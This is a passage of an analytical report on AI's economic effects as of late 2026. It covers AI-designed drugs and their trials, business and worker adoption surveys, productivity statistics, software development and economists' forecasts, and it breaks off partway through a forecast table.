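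That is a difference of almost 119 mL, but each group had only about 18 patients. IntuitionLabs gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the treated group's gain, or 87.5 mL either way. If the placebo average was about as uncertain, the margin on the difference is about 124 mL (87.5 × √2), so the drug may have had no effect on breathing. These figures are also for the best of the three schedules, 60 mg once a day. The Phase 3 trial will run for 52 weeks with 320 patients. If half of them get a placebo, each group will be about nine times as large, and the margin should shrink to roughly a third. Results are unlikely before 2028.

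Zasocitinib has much stronger evidence. Takeda tested it against Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb psoriasis pill that acts on the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, according to Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes part of the gap to how selectively the drug acts on TYK2, which depends on its design. The FDA is giving the drug a priority review, and some analysts expect sales to reach $5 billion a year, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

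By then Sotyktu had shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a proven target, and Takeda's $4 billion purchase shows that such a molecule can be very valuable. The drug provides little evidence about whether AI can find new targets, which is where most of the potential gain lies.

The other results are mixed. Recursion used AI to match REC-4881, which it licensed from Takeda, to an inherited disease that causes hundreds of growths in the bowel. The drug reduced patients' growths by a median of 43% over three months, according to PharmaVoice. Recursion had disappointing results with two other drugs and cut back its pipeline. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. These failures are unsurprising, since more than nine in ten programmes in the industry fail, and they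 are too few to show whether AI drugs do better or worse than others.

### Faster at the start, no change yet at the end

Scientists at seven large drug companies, including GSK, Novartis and Eli Lilly, told Reuters in November 2026 that AI had sped up their early work that year, cutting the time needed to produce new molecules and get them into trials by up to half. Novartis said its average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate had fallen from three years to 18–24 months.

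The companies reported these figures themselves and chose which ones to give. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without AI. But several companies describe gains of about the same size, and The Next Web's estimate of 30–40% for early discovery is similar.

Other journalists have looked at late development and found little change. Primack and Rychlewski point out that very few AI medicines have got past Phase 2, and quote Bender's group calling AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* made a similar argument in December 2026, saying that human testing takes about seven years and that no algorithm can skip it.

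Both accounts can be true, because they describe different stages. If a candidate from one of Novartis's faster projects enters Phase 1 in 2027 and takes the median time, it will reach the market in about 2036. The shortage of late-stage successes in 2026 therefore reflects the tools and choices of several years earlier. The 75 molecules that had entered trials by late 2023 will be a fairer test. At a success rate of 7.9%, about six would win approval, and at double that rate, about twelve would. Most of the approval decisions will come in the early 2030s.

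Sceptics can still fairly criticise people who promised quicker results. The number of AI-enabled candidates in trials also grew by only about 10% in the eight months to March 2026, which looks slow if early research now takes half the time. But the count may miss large companies' candidates because they may not be labelled as AI-enabled, and it was made too early to reflect savings from 2026. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count, expects the number to rise sharply within three years, but he does not expect regulators to approve the drugs any sooner.

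Pfizer's account falls between the two. Its chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told *MIT Technology Review* that the company uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports from 140 countries. It also has its own model for generating molecules. Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials, and Boshoff says AI is helping gradually, "creeping into everything we are doing every day". Large firms usually adopt a general-purpose technology this way, one task at a time and without changing what they sell.

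### Whether AI can shorten the trials

OpenAI cites an analysis estimating that AI tools could shorten the clinical phases of drug development by more than 20%. These phases take a median of 8.3 years, so that would save at least 1.7 years, almost as much as halving early research. The time would be saved by choosing patients better, measuring results sooner and replacing some studies with simulation.

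Using AI to choose patients for trials has the most potential. Suppose a drug works in only half of the people with a disease. If AI could identify that half, the company could enrol only them, and the average effect in the trial would double. The trial would then need a quarter as many patients, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. To find them, the company would screen half as many people as it would otherwise have enrolled. It would also be less likely to abandon a useful drug. But it needs to know before the trial what sets those patients apart, and researchers often learn that only from earlier trials of the same drug. Regulators may also approve the drug only for the half of patients who respond.

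A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size in place of survival. It can save years when it changes sooner than the outcome. In December 2025 the FDA approved the use of an AI tool called AIM-NASH for assessing liver disease in trials. More consistent assessments should make results less noisy, but they don't make the liver respond to treatment any faster. To show that a new surrogate predicts survival, researchers still have to follow patients long enough to measure survival.

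The best example of time saved in the clinic comes from Sanofi, which told Reuters that an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig, an asthma drug, and saved at least a year. A year would be about 12% of the median clinical development time. Skipping the study risks taking a poor dose into the large trials. Makers of COVID-19 vaccines accepted a similar risk in an emergency.

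Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, doubts that AI will reach the expensive parts of a trial. He told Axios that he expects it to help with statistics, closing databases and writing documents for the FDA, but not to solve the problems of opening hundreds of sites, negotiating with them and enrolling patients. His view is supported by the slow spread of trial software and by trials getting longer while companies adopted it. But his objection is about running trials, and better patient selection or a skipped study would reduce the number of patients and trials a company needs.

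### How AI drug companies have tried to earn money

Many of the early companies tried to sell software to drug makers. The investor Marta Zanchi told pharmaphorum that this "hasn't really worked very well". Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says everyone has access to the same algorithms, which leaves a seller little power over the price. Companies with unusual data are in a stronger position. Basecamp Research, for example, collects genetic samples from more than 200 places around the world to train its models.

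Many software sellers turned to partnerships, in which they help find a drug and a larger company tests and sells it. In a deal with the drug maker Incyte, the AI company Genesis can earn more than $232 million per programme, plus royalties, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). AstraZeneca and the AI company insitro have agreed a partnership worth $1.5 billion, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026). The totals in such deals usually include milestone payments that depend on the drug's progress. If the whole $232 million were paid only on approval, it would be worth about $18 million on average for a candidate entering Phase 1. Some milestones come earlier, so the true value is higher, but still far below $232 million.

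A company that develops its own drugs keeps more of the profit and bears the losses when they fail. Recursion aimed for 100 clinical-stage candidates in its first ten years. After about ten years it had four, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. In September 2024 Recursion reported that a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels was safe but showed little sign of working, and its shares fell by more than 10%, according to Fortune (2025). Recursion then absorbed its rival Exscientia in an all-share deal worth $688 million. A merger can combine two companies' cash and remove duplicate costs, but it doesn't change each drug's chance of success.

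*Sluggish Corporate AI Adoption Has Motivated Entrepreneurs To Pick Their Spots* (Shaywitz, 2025) describes a newer approach, in which a start-up licenses a drug already in trials, uses its technology to run the next trial more efficiently, and licenses the drug back to a large company at a higher price. The start-up avoids the wait for early research and concentrates on the most expensive stage. This works only if the technology makes a real difference, which Shaywitz warns is easy to overestimate. For example, genetic tests can predict how fast a patient will break down the blood thinner warfarin, but most doctors don't use them because starting with a low dose and adjusting it works about as well.

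### AI developers move into drugs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began developing drugs about a year after it started selling software to scientists. It launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 and announced its own drug discovery work in October 2026, according to *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026). In between, it bought the start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for $400 million in shares, and Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on rare diseases. It also released Claude Science, which can carry out an analysis across many databases and tools from a single instruction (MedCity News, 2026). Anthropic says it runs its own programmes because working on real drugs is the best way to find the bottlenecks, according to *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026).

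Starting to change a business model within a year is very quick, but earning money from the new one will take much longer. If Anthropic's first programme began in October 2026 and took 13 years, the drug would go on sale in late 2039. Halving the time spent on early research would bring that forward to late 2037. Anthropic could earn money from drugs sooner by buying a drug already in trials, or a company that already sells drugs. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects one of the leading AI developers to buy a whole drug company in 2027.

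*MIT Technology Review* is doubtful about such plans. It points out that the tech industry has never created a successful drug company, and that a drug company needs factories, regulatory experts and several thousand sales staff. Buying a drug company would supply these, but the buyer would still have the usual failure rate until its own candidates had gone through trials.

Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been designing drugs with AI for longer. It uses successors of AlphaFold and has partnerships with Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion and, two days later, signed a research deal with Merck. It had aimed to start its first human trials in late 2026, according to Dubach, but had not begun any when *MIT Technology Review* published its article on 4 December. Investors are therefore relying on laboratory results and its partners'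 confidence.

Drug companies disagree about whether AI developers are competitors or partners. GSK's chief scientific officer, Tony Wood, calls Anthropic "another competitor", while Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk see AI developers more as partners. Aliza Apple of Eli Lilly said her company first saw them as vendors and increasingly sees them as collaborators. She was more skeptical of talk of curing all diseases, saying, "It would be great for them to cure one." Novo Nordisk and Sanofi use AI widely but do not let AI developers train models on their private data. This limits what the developers can learn about why drugs fail and gives them a reason to open their own laboratories and buy companies.

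### What executives expect

Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 50 senior executives at drug and biotech companies. On average, they expected AI to cut drug development costs by 16% "over time", with no date given, according to PharmaVoice. Almost nine in ten expected a high or very high degree of disruption. With only 50 respondents, that share has a margin of error of about eight points, even if the executives were typical of the industry.

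Doubling the success rate would cut the cost of each approved drug by much more than 16%, because companies would pay for about half as many trials per approval. The executives therefore seem to expect AI to make work on each drug cheaper without greatly changing how many drugs succeed. That fits their view that AI is not yet fully validated in drug development.

Matt Truppo, who heads AI strategy for Sanofi's research division, expects early discovery across more than 100 of the company's programmes to take 20–25% less time within two years and perhaps 50% less within five. Novartis already reports cuts of a third to a half, so Truppo's forecast is cautious for a company that has made AI a priority.

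Laura Matz, chief science and technology officer at Merck KGaA, said in April 2026 that many companies had seen very small returns on their AI spending because they had not worked out where in the whole process AI would make a difference, as Moran reports in *Pharma industry faces long haul to get return on investment from AI* (2026). Ziv Bar-Joseph, who used to run data and computational science for Sanofi's researchers, found that his colleagues rarely objected to AI in principle, but that it was very hard to change the way they worked. Staff left, priorities shifted, and sometimes Sanofi decided to buy a tool after his team had begun to build one.

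## AI in offices and factories outside medicine

Most firms don't need a regulator's permission to use AI, and they can often see within days whether it has helped with a task. If licences and clinical trials were the main causes of delay in medicine, offices and ordinary factories should be changing much faster than drug companies. Office and factory staff have taken up generative AI quickly, even compared with the personal computer, but few of their employers report any effect on productivity so far. Software development is the clearest exception.

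### People, firms and changed businesses

"AI adoption" can mean that people use AI, that firms use it to produce what they sell, or that it has changed firms' business models. News reports often quote a figure for one as if it described another.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI since August 2024. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes their results, 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2026, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using it and estimated that it saved them 2.1% of those hours. For a 40-hour week, that is an average of about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved per worker, including workers who don't use it.

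*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers and the share of hours had both fallen since May, when they were 45.2% and 6.3%. Each round of the survey has about 4,500 respondents, so sampling error could explain a change of two or three points but probably not one of almost five. August holidays may have contributed. But *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) finds that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

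The best source on AI use by firms is the US Census Bureau's survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every result for the past year. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% on 1 November 2026.

The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Goldschlag distinguishes a business that uses AI only to automate customer service from one whose workers need it to make the product. On the narrower question, the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, the last available figure.

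The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question explains that the term means AI. The result was 24.6% just before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% after it, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people.

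Other estimates of the share of firms using AI are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that over half of the businesses tracked by Ramp, a corporate spending company, paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) puts the share at 55.9% and cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses, and over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

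Firm size explains some of the gap. The Census survey counts each firm once, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, the share of firms using AI was 40.7% among those with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% among those with fewer than 50.

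Firm size cannot explain the whole gap, because the Federal Reserve (2026) cites a survey of executives in which the share is 78% when weighted by employment. The person who fills in the Census form may also not know whether staff use AI. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, more than the 32% who worked for firms that reported using any AI. Unless public employees account for the difference, some people were using generative AI at firms that told the Census Bureau they used no AI.

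| Measure (United States) | Latest share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Ramp's business customers that pay for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 25.0% | November 2026 |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 10% | September 2025 |
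| Firms whose business model AI has changed | No count found | – |

The closest available measure of how many firms have changed their business models is from the McKinsey survey, in which 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit. A firm can raise its profit by doing the same work more cheaply, so the share with a new business model is probably well below 37%.

### Compared with personal computers and the internet

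Within two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, according to Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024). The internet had reached 20% two years after its launch, and personal computers had reached 20% after three.

At first this lead came from use outside work. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that generative AI had spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer had. AI has since spread faster there too, reaching about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers needed, according to the tracker.

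The comparison with early office computers favours AI, because an employer in the 1980s had to buy each worker a machine that could cost thousands of dollars, whereas ChatGPT opened in a browser on a computer the firm already owned. AI adoption therefore mostly skips the years that factories spent waiting for cheap electricity and offices for cheap computers, but firms still need time to reorganise.

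AI use is also what Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call "widespread but shallow". Some workers in most occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do, so colleagues with nearly the same job often work in different ways. This suggests that many employers have let workers decide whether to use it.

Firms are adopting AI at a pace closer to that of past technologies. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the eleven months before the October rewording, which fits a logistic curve with a k of about 0.5. At that rate, AI would take almost nine years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, about the same as Mansfield's estimate for a typical innovation in brewing. Responses to the older question about producing goods and services give nearly the same k for 2023 to 2025.

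But Mansfield studied only major firms, and large firms are adopting AI faster. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. If that pace continued, half of them would be using AI by the spring of 2027, between four and five years after ChatGPT's launch. Mansfield's average for the same stage was five to ten years. The comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because the Census question also covers machine learning and voice recognition, which some firms had long before ChatGPT.

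Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. Around the start of 2026, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and by July nearly 22% were. In the period to early May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use reached 25% in November, slightly more than firms had expected.

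### What executives and payroll records show

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, though executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

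The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year, with output rising 0.8% and staff numbers falling 0.7%. Employees at such firms instead expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%, so at least one of the two employment forecasts is wrong.

Executives have trouble noticing small effects. If a firm's sales normally rise or fall by 5% a year, its executives can't tell whether AI has added 1%. The three-year window also began soon after ChatGPT's launch, when most firms had barely started using AI. The answers are good evidence against large gains at typical firms by early 2026, but weak evidence against small ones.

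A newer round of the survey, from May to July 2026, covered seven countries. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years. Firms in most of the countries expected to use generative AI less. If these expectations are right, most of the remaining growth will have to come from existing users applying AI to more of their work.

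The Census Bureau has also asked firms whether AI changed their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% said no, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Only about 18% of firms were using AI, so the 4.3% that reported a change could be almost a quarter of the users. But two years earlier, 5.4% of firms reported a change when about 5% were using AI. Some of those firms must have stopped using it, been describing the effects of another firm's AI, or answered by mistake. Similar answers could account for many of the changes reported in 2025–26, because so few firms reported one.

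In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that using chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the eleven occupations they studied, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, choosing occupations where chatbots looked useful, such as accounting, teaching, journalism and software development. They then linked the answers to government records and compared how pay and hours changed for workers who did and did not use chatbots.

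The Danish workers who used chatbots reported saving only about 3% of their hours, and very little of that showed up in their pay. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard have since revised the paper and retitled it *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, cites the revision among several studies showing that AI had remarkably little effect on employment in its first few years.

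Another of those studies, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, shows that AI can raise productivity substantially in the right workplace. It followed 5,172 customer-support staff as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff with access resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced staff improved most, while the best worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

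The two results are compatible. Support staff who finish one chat early go straight to the next, so the employer gets the saved time without changing anything. A Danish teacher who plans a lesson in half the time still teaches the same class for the same hour. To get more output from the saved time, the school would have to change timetables or class sizes, which is a complementary investment.

### Factories that lost productivity first

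Years before ChatGPT, manufacturers were using AI for tasks such as predicting machine failures and spotting faulty parts. Their experience is the most direct test of whether AI follows the productivity J-curve.

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to collect data from tens of thousands of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that started using AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also bought more robots, cut staff and, like MacroMed, accumulated more half-finished goods.

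The size of the loss is much less clear than the fact that it happened. MIT Sloan's summary of the research gives an average fall of 1.33 percentage points after allowing for differences such as firm size and age. When the researchers corrected for the fact that firms choose whether to adopt AI, the estimated loss rose to about 60 points. Few factories could survive losing more than half their productivity. Such corrections also estimate the effect only on firms that some outside influence led to adopt, and those firms may be unusual. The 60-point estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a typical factory should expect.

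The losses were mainly at older businesses. Many of them abandoned structured management practices, such as tracking production targets, after adopting AI, which accounted for about a third of their losses. Younger firms and firms with a growth strategy did better. A young plant, like MacroMed's new one, has fewer routines for a new system to disrupt.

The firms that recovered were early adopters, manufacturers that had begun using AI before 2017. They grew faster than others by 2021, so their gains showed up at least four years after adoption, which is close to the four-year drag that Peng found for computers and telecommunications. But the result covers only firms that survived. If AI projects contributed to some factory closures, early adopters did worse on average than the result suggests.

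American manufacturing productivity shows no general recovery yet. Output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 2.0% a year since 1987. Growth was even slower between 2007 and 2019, at 0.1% a year, when few factories had any AI, so the recent weakness should not be blamed on an AI-driven dip.

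### Why software changed first

In 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which lets its AI model Claude edit files and run programs itself. Nineteen months later, in September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic. The figure is from the company's filing to go public, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

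A programmer can run thousands of automated tests on new code in minutes, and a failed test hurts nobody because customers do not have the code yet. A drug company may wait years for a Phase 2 trial to show that it chose the wrong target. Automated tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, so engineers still have to review important changes. But they can reject a bad attempt and ask the AI for another with little time or money lost.

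Software work is also entirely digital, so the model can read the whole product, which it could not do for a factory, and changes can take effect without anyone installing equipment. Most software also needs no licence, with exceptions such as aircraft controls and medical devices.

Anthropic's engineers also have the advantage of building the tool they use, so they can fix it when it annoys them, whereas the first electric factories had to wait for toolmakers. Unlike the football cutters in Sialkot, Anthropic's staff have strong reason to want the tool to succeed.

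For the same reasons, Anthropic shows how quickly AI can spread through a firm under the best conditions, and an insurance company's programmers will probably take longer. Early trials in more ordinary settings gave mixed results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. In a smaller trial in early 2025, the evaluator METR found that AI made sixteen experienced programmers 19% slower on projects they knew well, although they believed it had made them faster. Both studies used tools far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of the gains available now. But METR's result shows that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, which is a reason for caution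 about the tracker's figures.

Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this does not mean that each produced 45 times as much value. Suppose an engineer spent 40% of their time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If AI made writing code instantaneous and nothing else changed, the engineer would finish 67% more work (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). To gain much more than that, a company has to speed up the other 60% too, and having engineers mainly direct and review AI is a step towards that.

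### Whether software firms earn money differently

Anthropic has already changed how it makes its products. There is less evidence on whether AI has changed how software firms earn their margin.

Many firms that sell software to businesses charge a monthly fee for each user. AI can reduce this revenue even as it makes the software more useful. A customer with 100 support staff at $50 each pays $5,000 a month. If the seller adds an AI agent that lets 60 people do the same work, the customer needs only 60 accounts and the bill falls to $3,000. The seller's costs also rise, because an AI model uses computing power every time it answers, whereas an extra user of ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing.

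Some sellers have responded by charging for the work their AI does instead of for each user. In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging 99 cents for each query its AI resolved. Salesforce launched its AI agents in 2024 at $2 a conversation. Both companies changed how they earn money within two years of ChatGPT's release, but they also kept selling ordinary subscriptions. It is unclear how much of the industry's revenue now comes from such pricing.

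According to the St. Louis Fed, the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has had the highest AI adoption rate among Ramp's customers since 2023. In every other sector, at least 92% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment. The share was lower in the information sector, but the great majority of firms there also reported no change.

### The latest American productivity figures

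American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated 3.6%, and economists had expected a revision to 4.5% (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). Output rose while hours worked stayed the same.

Productivity growth in a single quarter is very weak evidence of a lasting change, and the longer trend is more informative. An annual rate of 4.9% means that output per hour rose by 1.2% in three months, which was half of the 2.4% rise over the whole year. In the previous three quarters, the annual rate averaged only about 1.6%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That is a clear improvement, but it only brings growth back to about its average since 1947 of 2.2%.

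Brynjolfsson believes AI is part of the reason. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he argued that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, and that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. His data were early, but productivity has continued to grow faster than it did in the 2010s.

Comparisons between industries give this view some support. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth in recent years. The relationship was statistically significant and about equally strong in Europe and the United States, but they do not claim that AI caused the faster growth.

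Syverson, his co-author on the J-curve, finds the data inconclusive. His main objection is that the faster growth began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which could have raised productivity without any new technology. He accepts that AI may have begun to contribute since then.

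Syverson also compared each sector's AI use in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Much of the weakness came from retailing, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms used AI. The correlation was more than twice as strong without retailing, but excluding a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is not a sound test.

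Even a strong link between AI use and productivity growth would be hard to interpret. Half of the 2019–25 period came before ChatGPT's release. The heaviest users of AI are information, finance and professional services, whose staff could also work from home most easily during the pandemic. If remote work raised productivity in those sectors, AI would appear to have helped them even if it hadn't.

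If workers had turned all the time they say AI saves them into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 2.1% since ChatGPT's launch, or a little over half a percentage point a year. By Syverson's figures, productivity growth since mid-2022 has been 0.7 points a year faster than in the 2010s. AI could therefore explain most of the acceleration, but only if workers estimate their savings correctly and turn all the saved time into output. The Danish pay records and the executives' answers suggest that much of it has not become extra output. But the 2.1% is a rough estimate that leaves out work AI does largely on its own, an omission that matters most in software.

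The J-curve makes the dispute harder to settle, because its supporters can interpret slow productivity growth as hidden investment and fast growth as the late rise that follows. But in the model, the late rise appears only once firms' unmeasured spending has stopped growing quickly. The share of firms using AI rose by almost half in the year to November 2026, so that spending is probably still growing. If so, official figures currently understate productivity, and the recent acceleration cannot be the late rise but must come from other causes or from AI gains large enough to outweigh the dip.

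More years of good figures would be stronger evidence that the acceleration is real, but they would not show what caused it. With computers, the most convincing evidence came from comparing firms that had reorganised with those that had not. The executive surveys have not yet produced such a comparison for AI, and because nine in ten firms reported no effect, there have been few gains to compare.

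## Forecasts of AI's near-term economic effect

Two forecasters who agree on how much AI will eventually add to output and how fast firms copy one another can still make very different forecasts for the next five years. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 6%, the gain at any time is proportional to the share of firms using AI, and that share follows a logistic curve with a growth rate (k) of 0.5. The forecast then depends only on when half of firms will have adopted AI.

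| Half of firms adopt by | Gain by year 5 | Gain by year 10 | Gain by year 15 | Gain by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 3.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Year 8 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Year 15 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

The highest forecast for year five is more than 90 times the lowest, but by year 20 they are only half a percentage point apart. Someone who finds no effect in year five can't tell whether a 6% gain will come later or not at all.

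With 25% of American firms using AI in November 2026 and a k of 0.5, half of all American firms would be using it by early 2029, and the gain by the end of 2030 would be 4.4%. This assumes that a firm gains as soon as it starts using AI. If gains came four years later, which is how long the initial drag from computers lasted in Goldman Sachs's estimate, the gain by the end of 2030 would be only 1.6%.

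Forecasts of job losses are just as sensitive to the assumed delay. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an AI improvement that lets firms produce the same output with less labour, while finding customers for extra output takes time. If the whole improvement arrives at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately. If it spreads over about seven years, they never fall by more than 0.23%. American payroll data up to early 2026 rule out the sudden fall but are consistent with either the gradual one or no effect.

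The 6% ceiling is also an assumption. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish technologies like the light bulb, which raise output once, from those like the microscope, which make research more productive and so can raise growth for much longer. They find signs that generative AI belongs in the second group, but expect its contribution to depend on how quickly firms integrate it, and firms have historically been slow to integrate new technologies.

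### What the main forecasts assume

The best-known low forecast is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. He took 19.9% of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of the exposed work within a decade. He also estimated that AI would save about 27% of the labour cost of the automated tasks, and that labour makes up about 57% of all costs. Multiplying these four numbers gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade. If firms automated all the exposed work, the gain would be 3.1%, more than four times as large.

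*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with newer inputs and gets a gain of 20%. It assumes that AI affects all of the exposed work within ten years, and it replaces the 27% saving with a productivity gain of 175.1%, projected from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. But a worker who becomes 175.1% more productive needs 36% of the original time to do the same work, so the saving is 64%. Using 64% in the same formula gives a gain of about 7%. That is still ten times Acemoglu's figure, but in proportional terms, most of the difference comes from dropping the limit on adoption rather than from better AI.

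Most other economists' estimates lie between these two. The table's figures for Acemoglu, Penn Wharton, and Aghion and Bunel come from a review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecast | AI's effect | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points a year on total factor productivity growth | About 23% of exposed work automated in ten years |
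| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 | Two-fifths of the 2075 gain arrives by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.5–1.3 points a year on total factor productivity growth | Varies across the range |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) | About 20% over ten years | All exposed work affected in ten years |

The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years in the countries most exposed to it. At the end of that period, productivity in those countries would be between 4% and 14% higher than it would have been without AI.

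Banks and official bodies build AI into their general growth forecasts, usually with little visible effect. Karger and colleagues compared nine forecasts of American GDP growth for 2025–29, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1% a year, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

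### What economists expect if AI improves quickly

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues also surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, and 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. They asked for forecasts of the American economy, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

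| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
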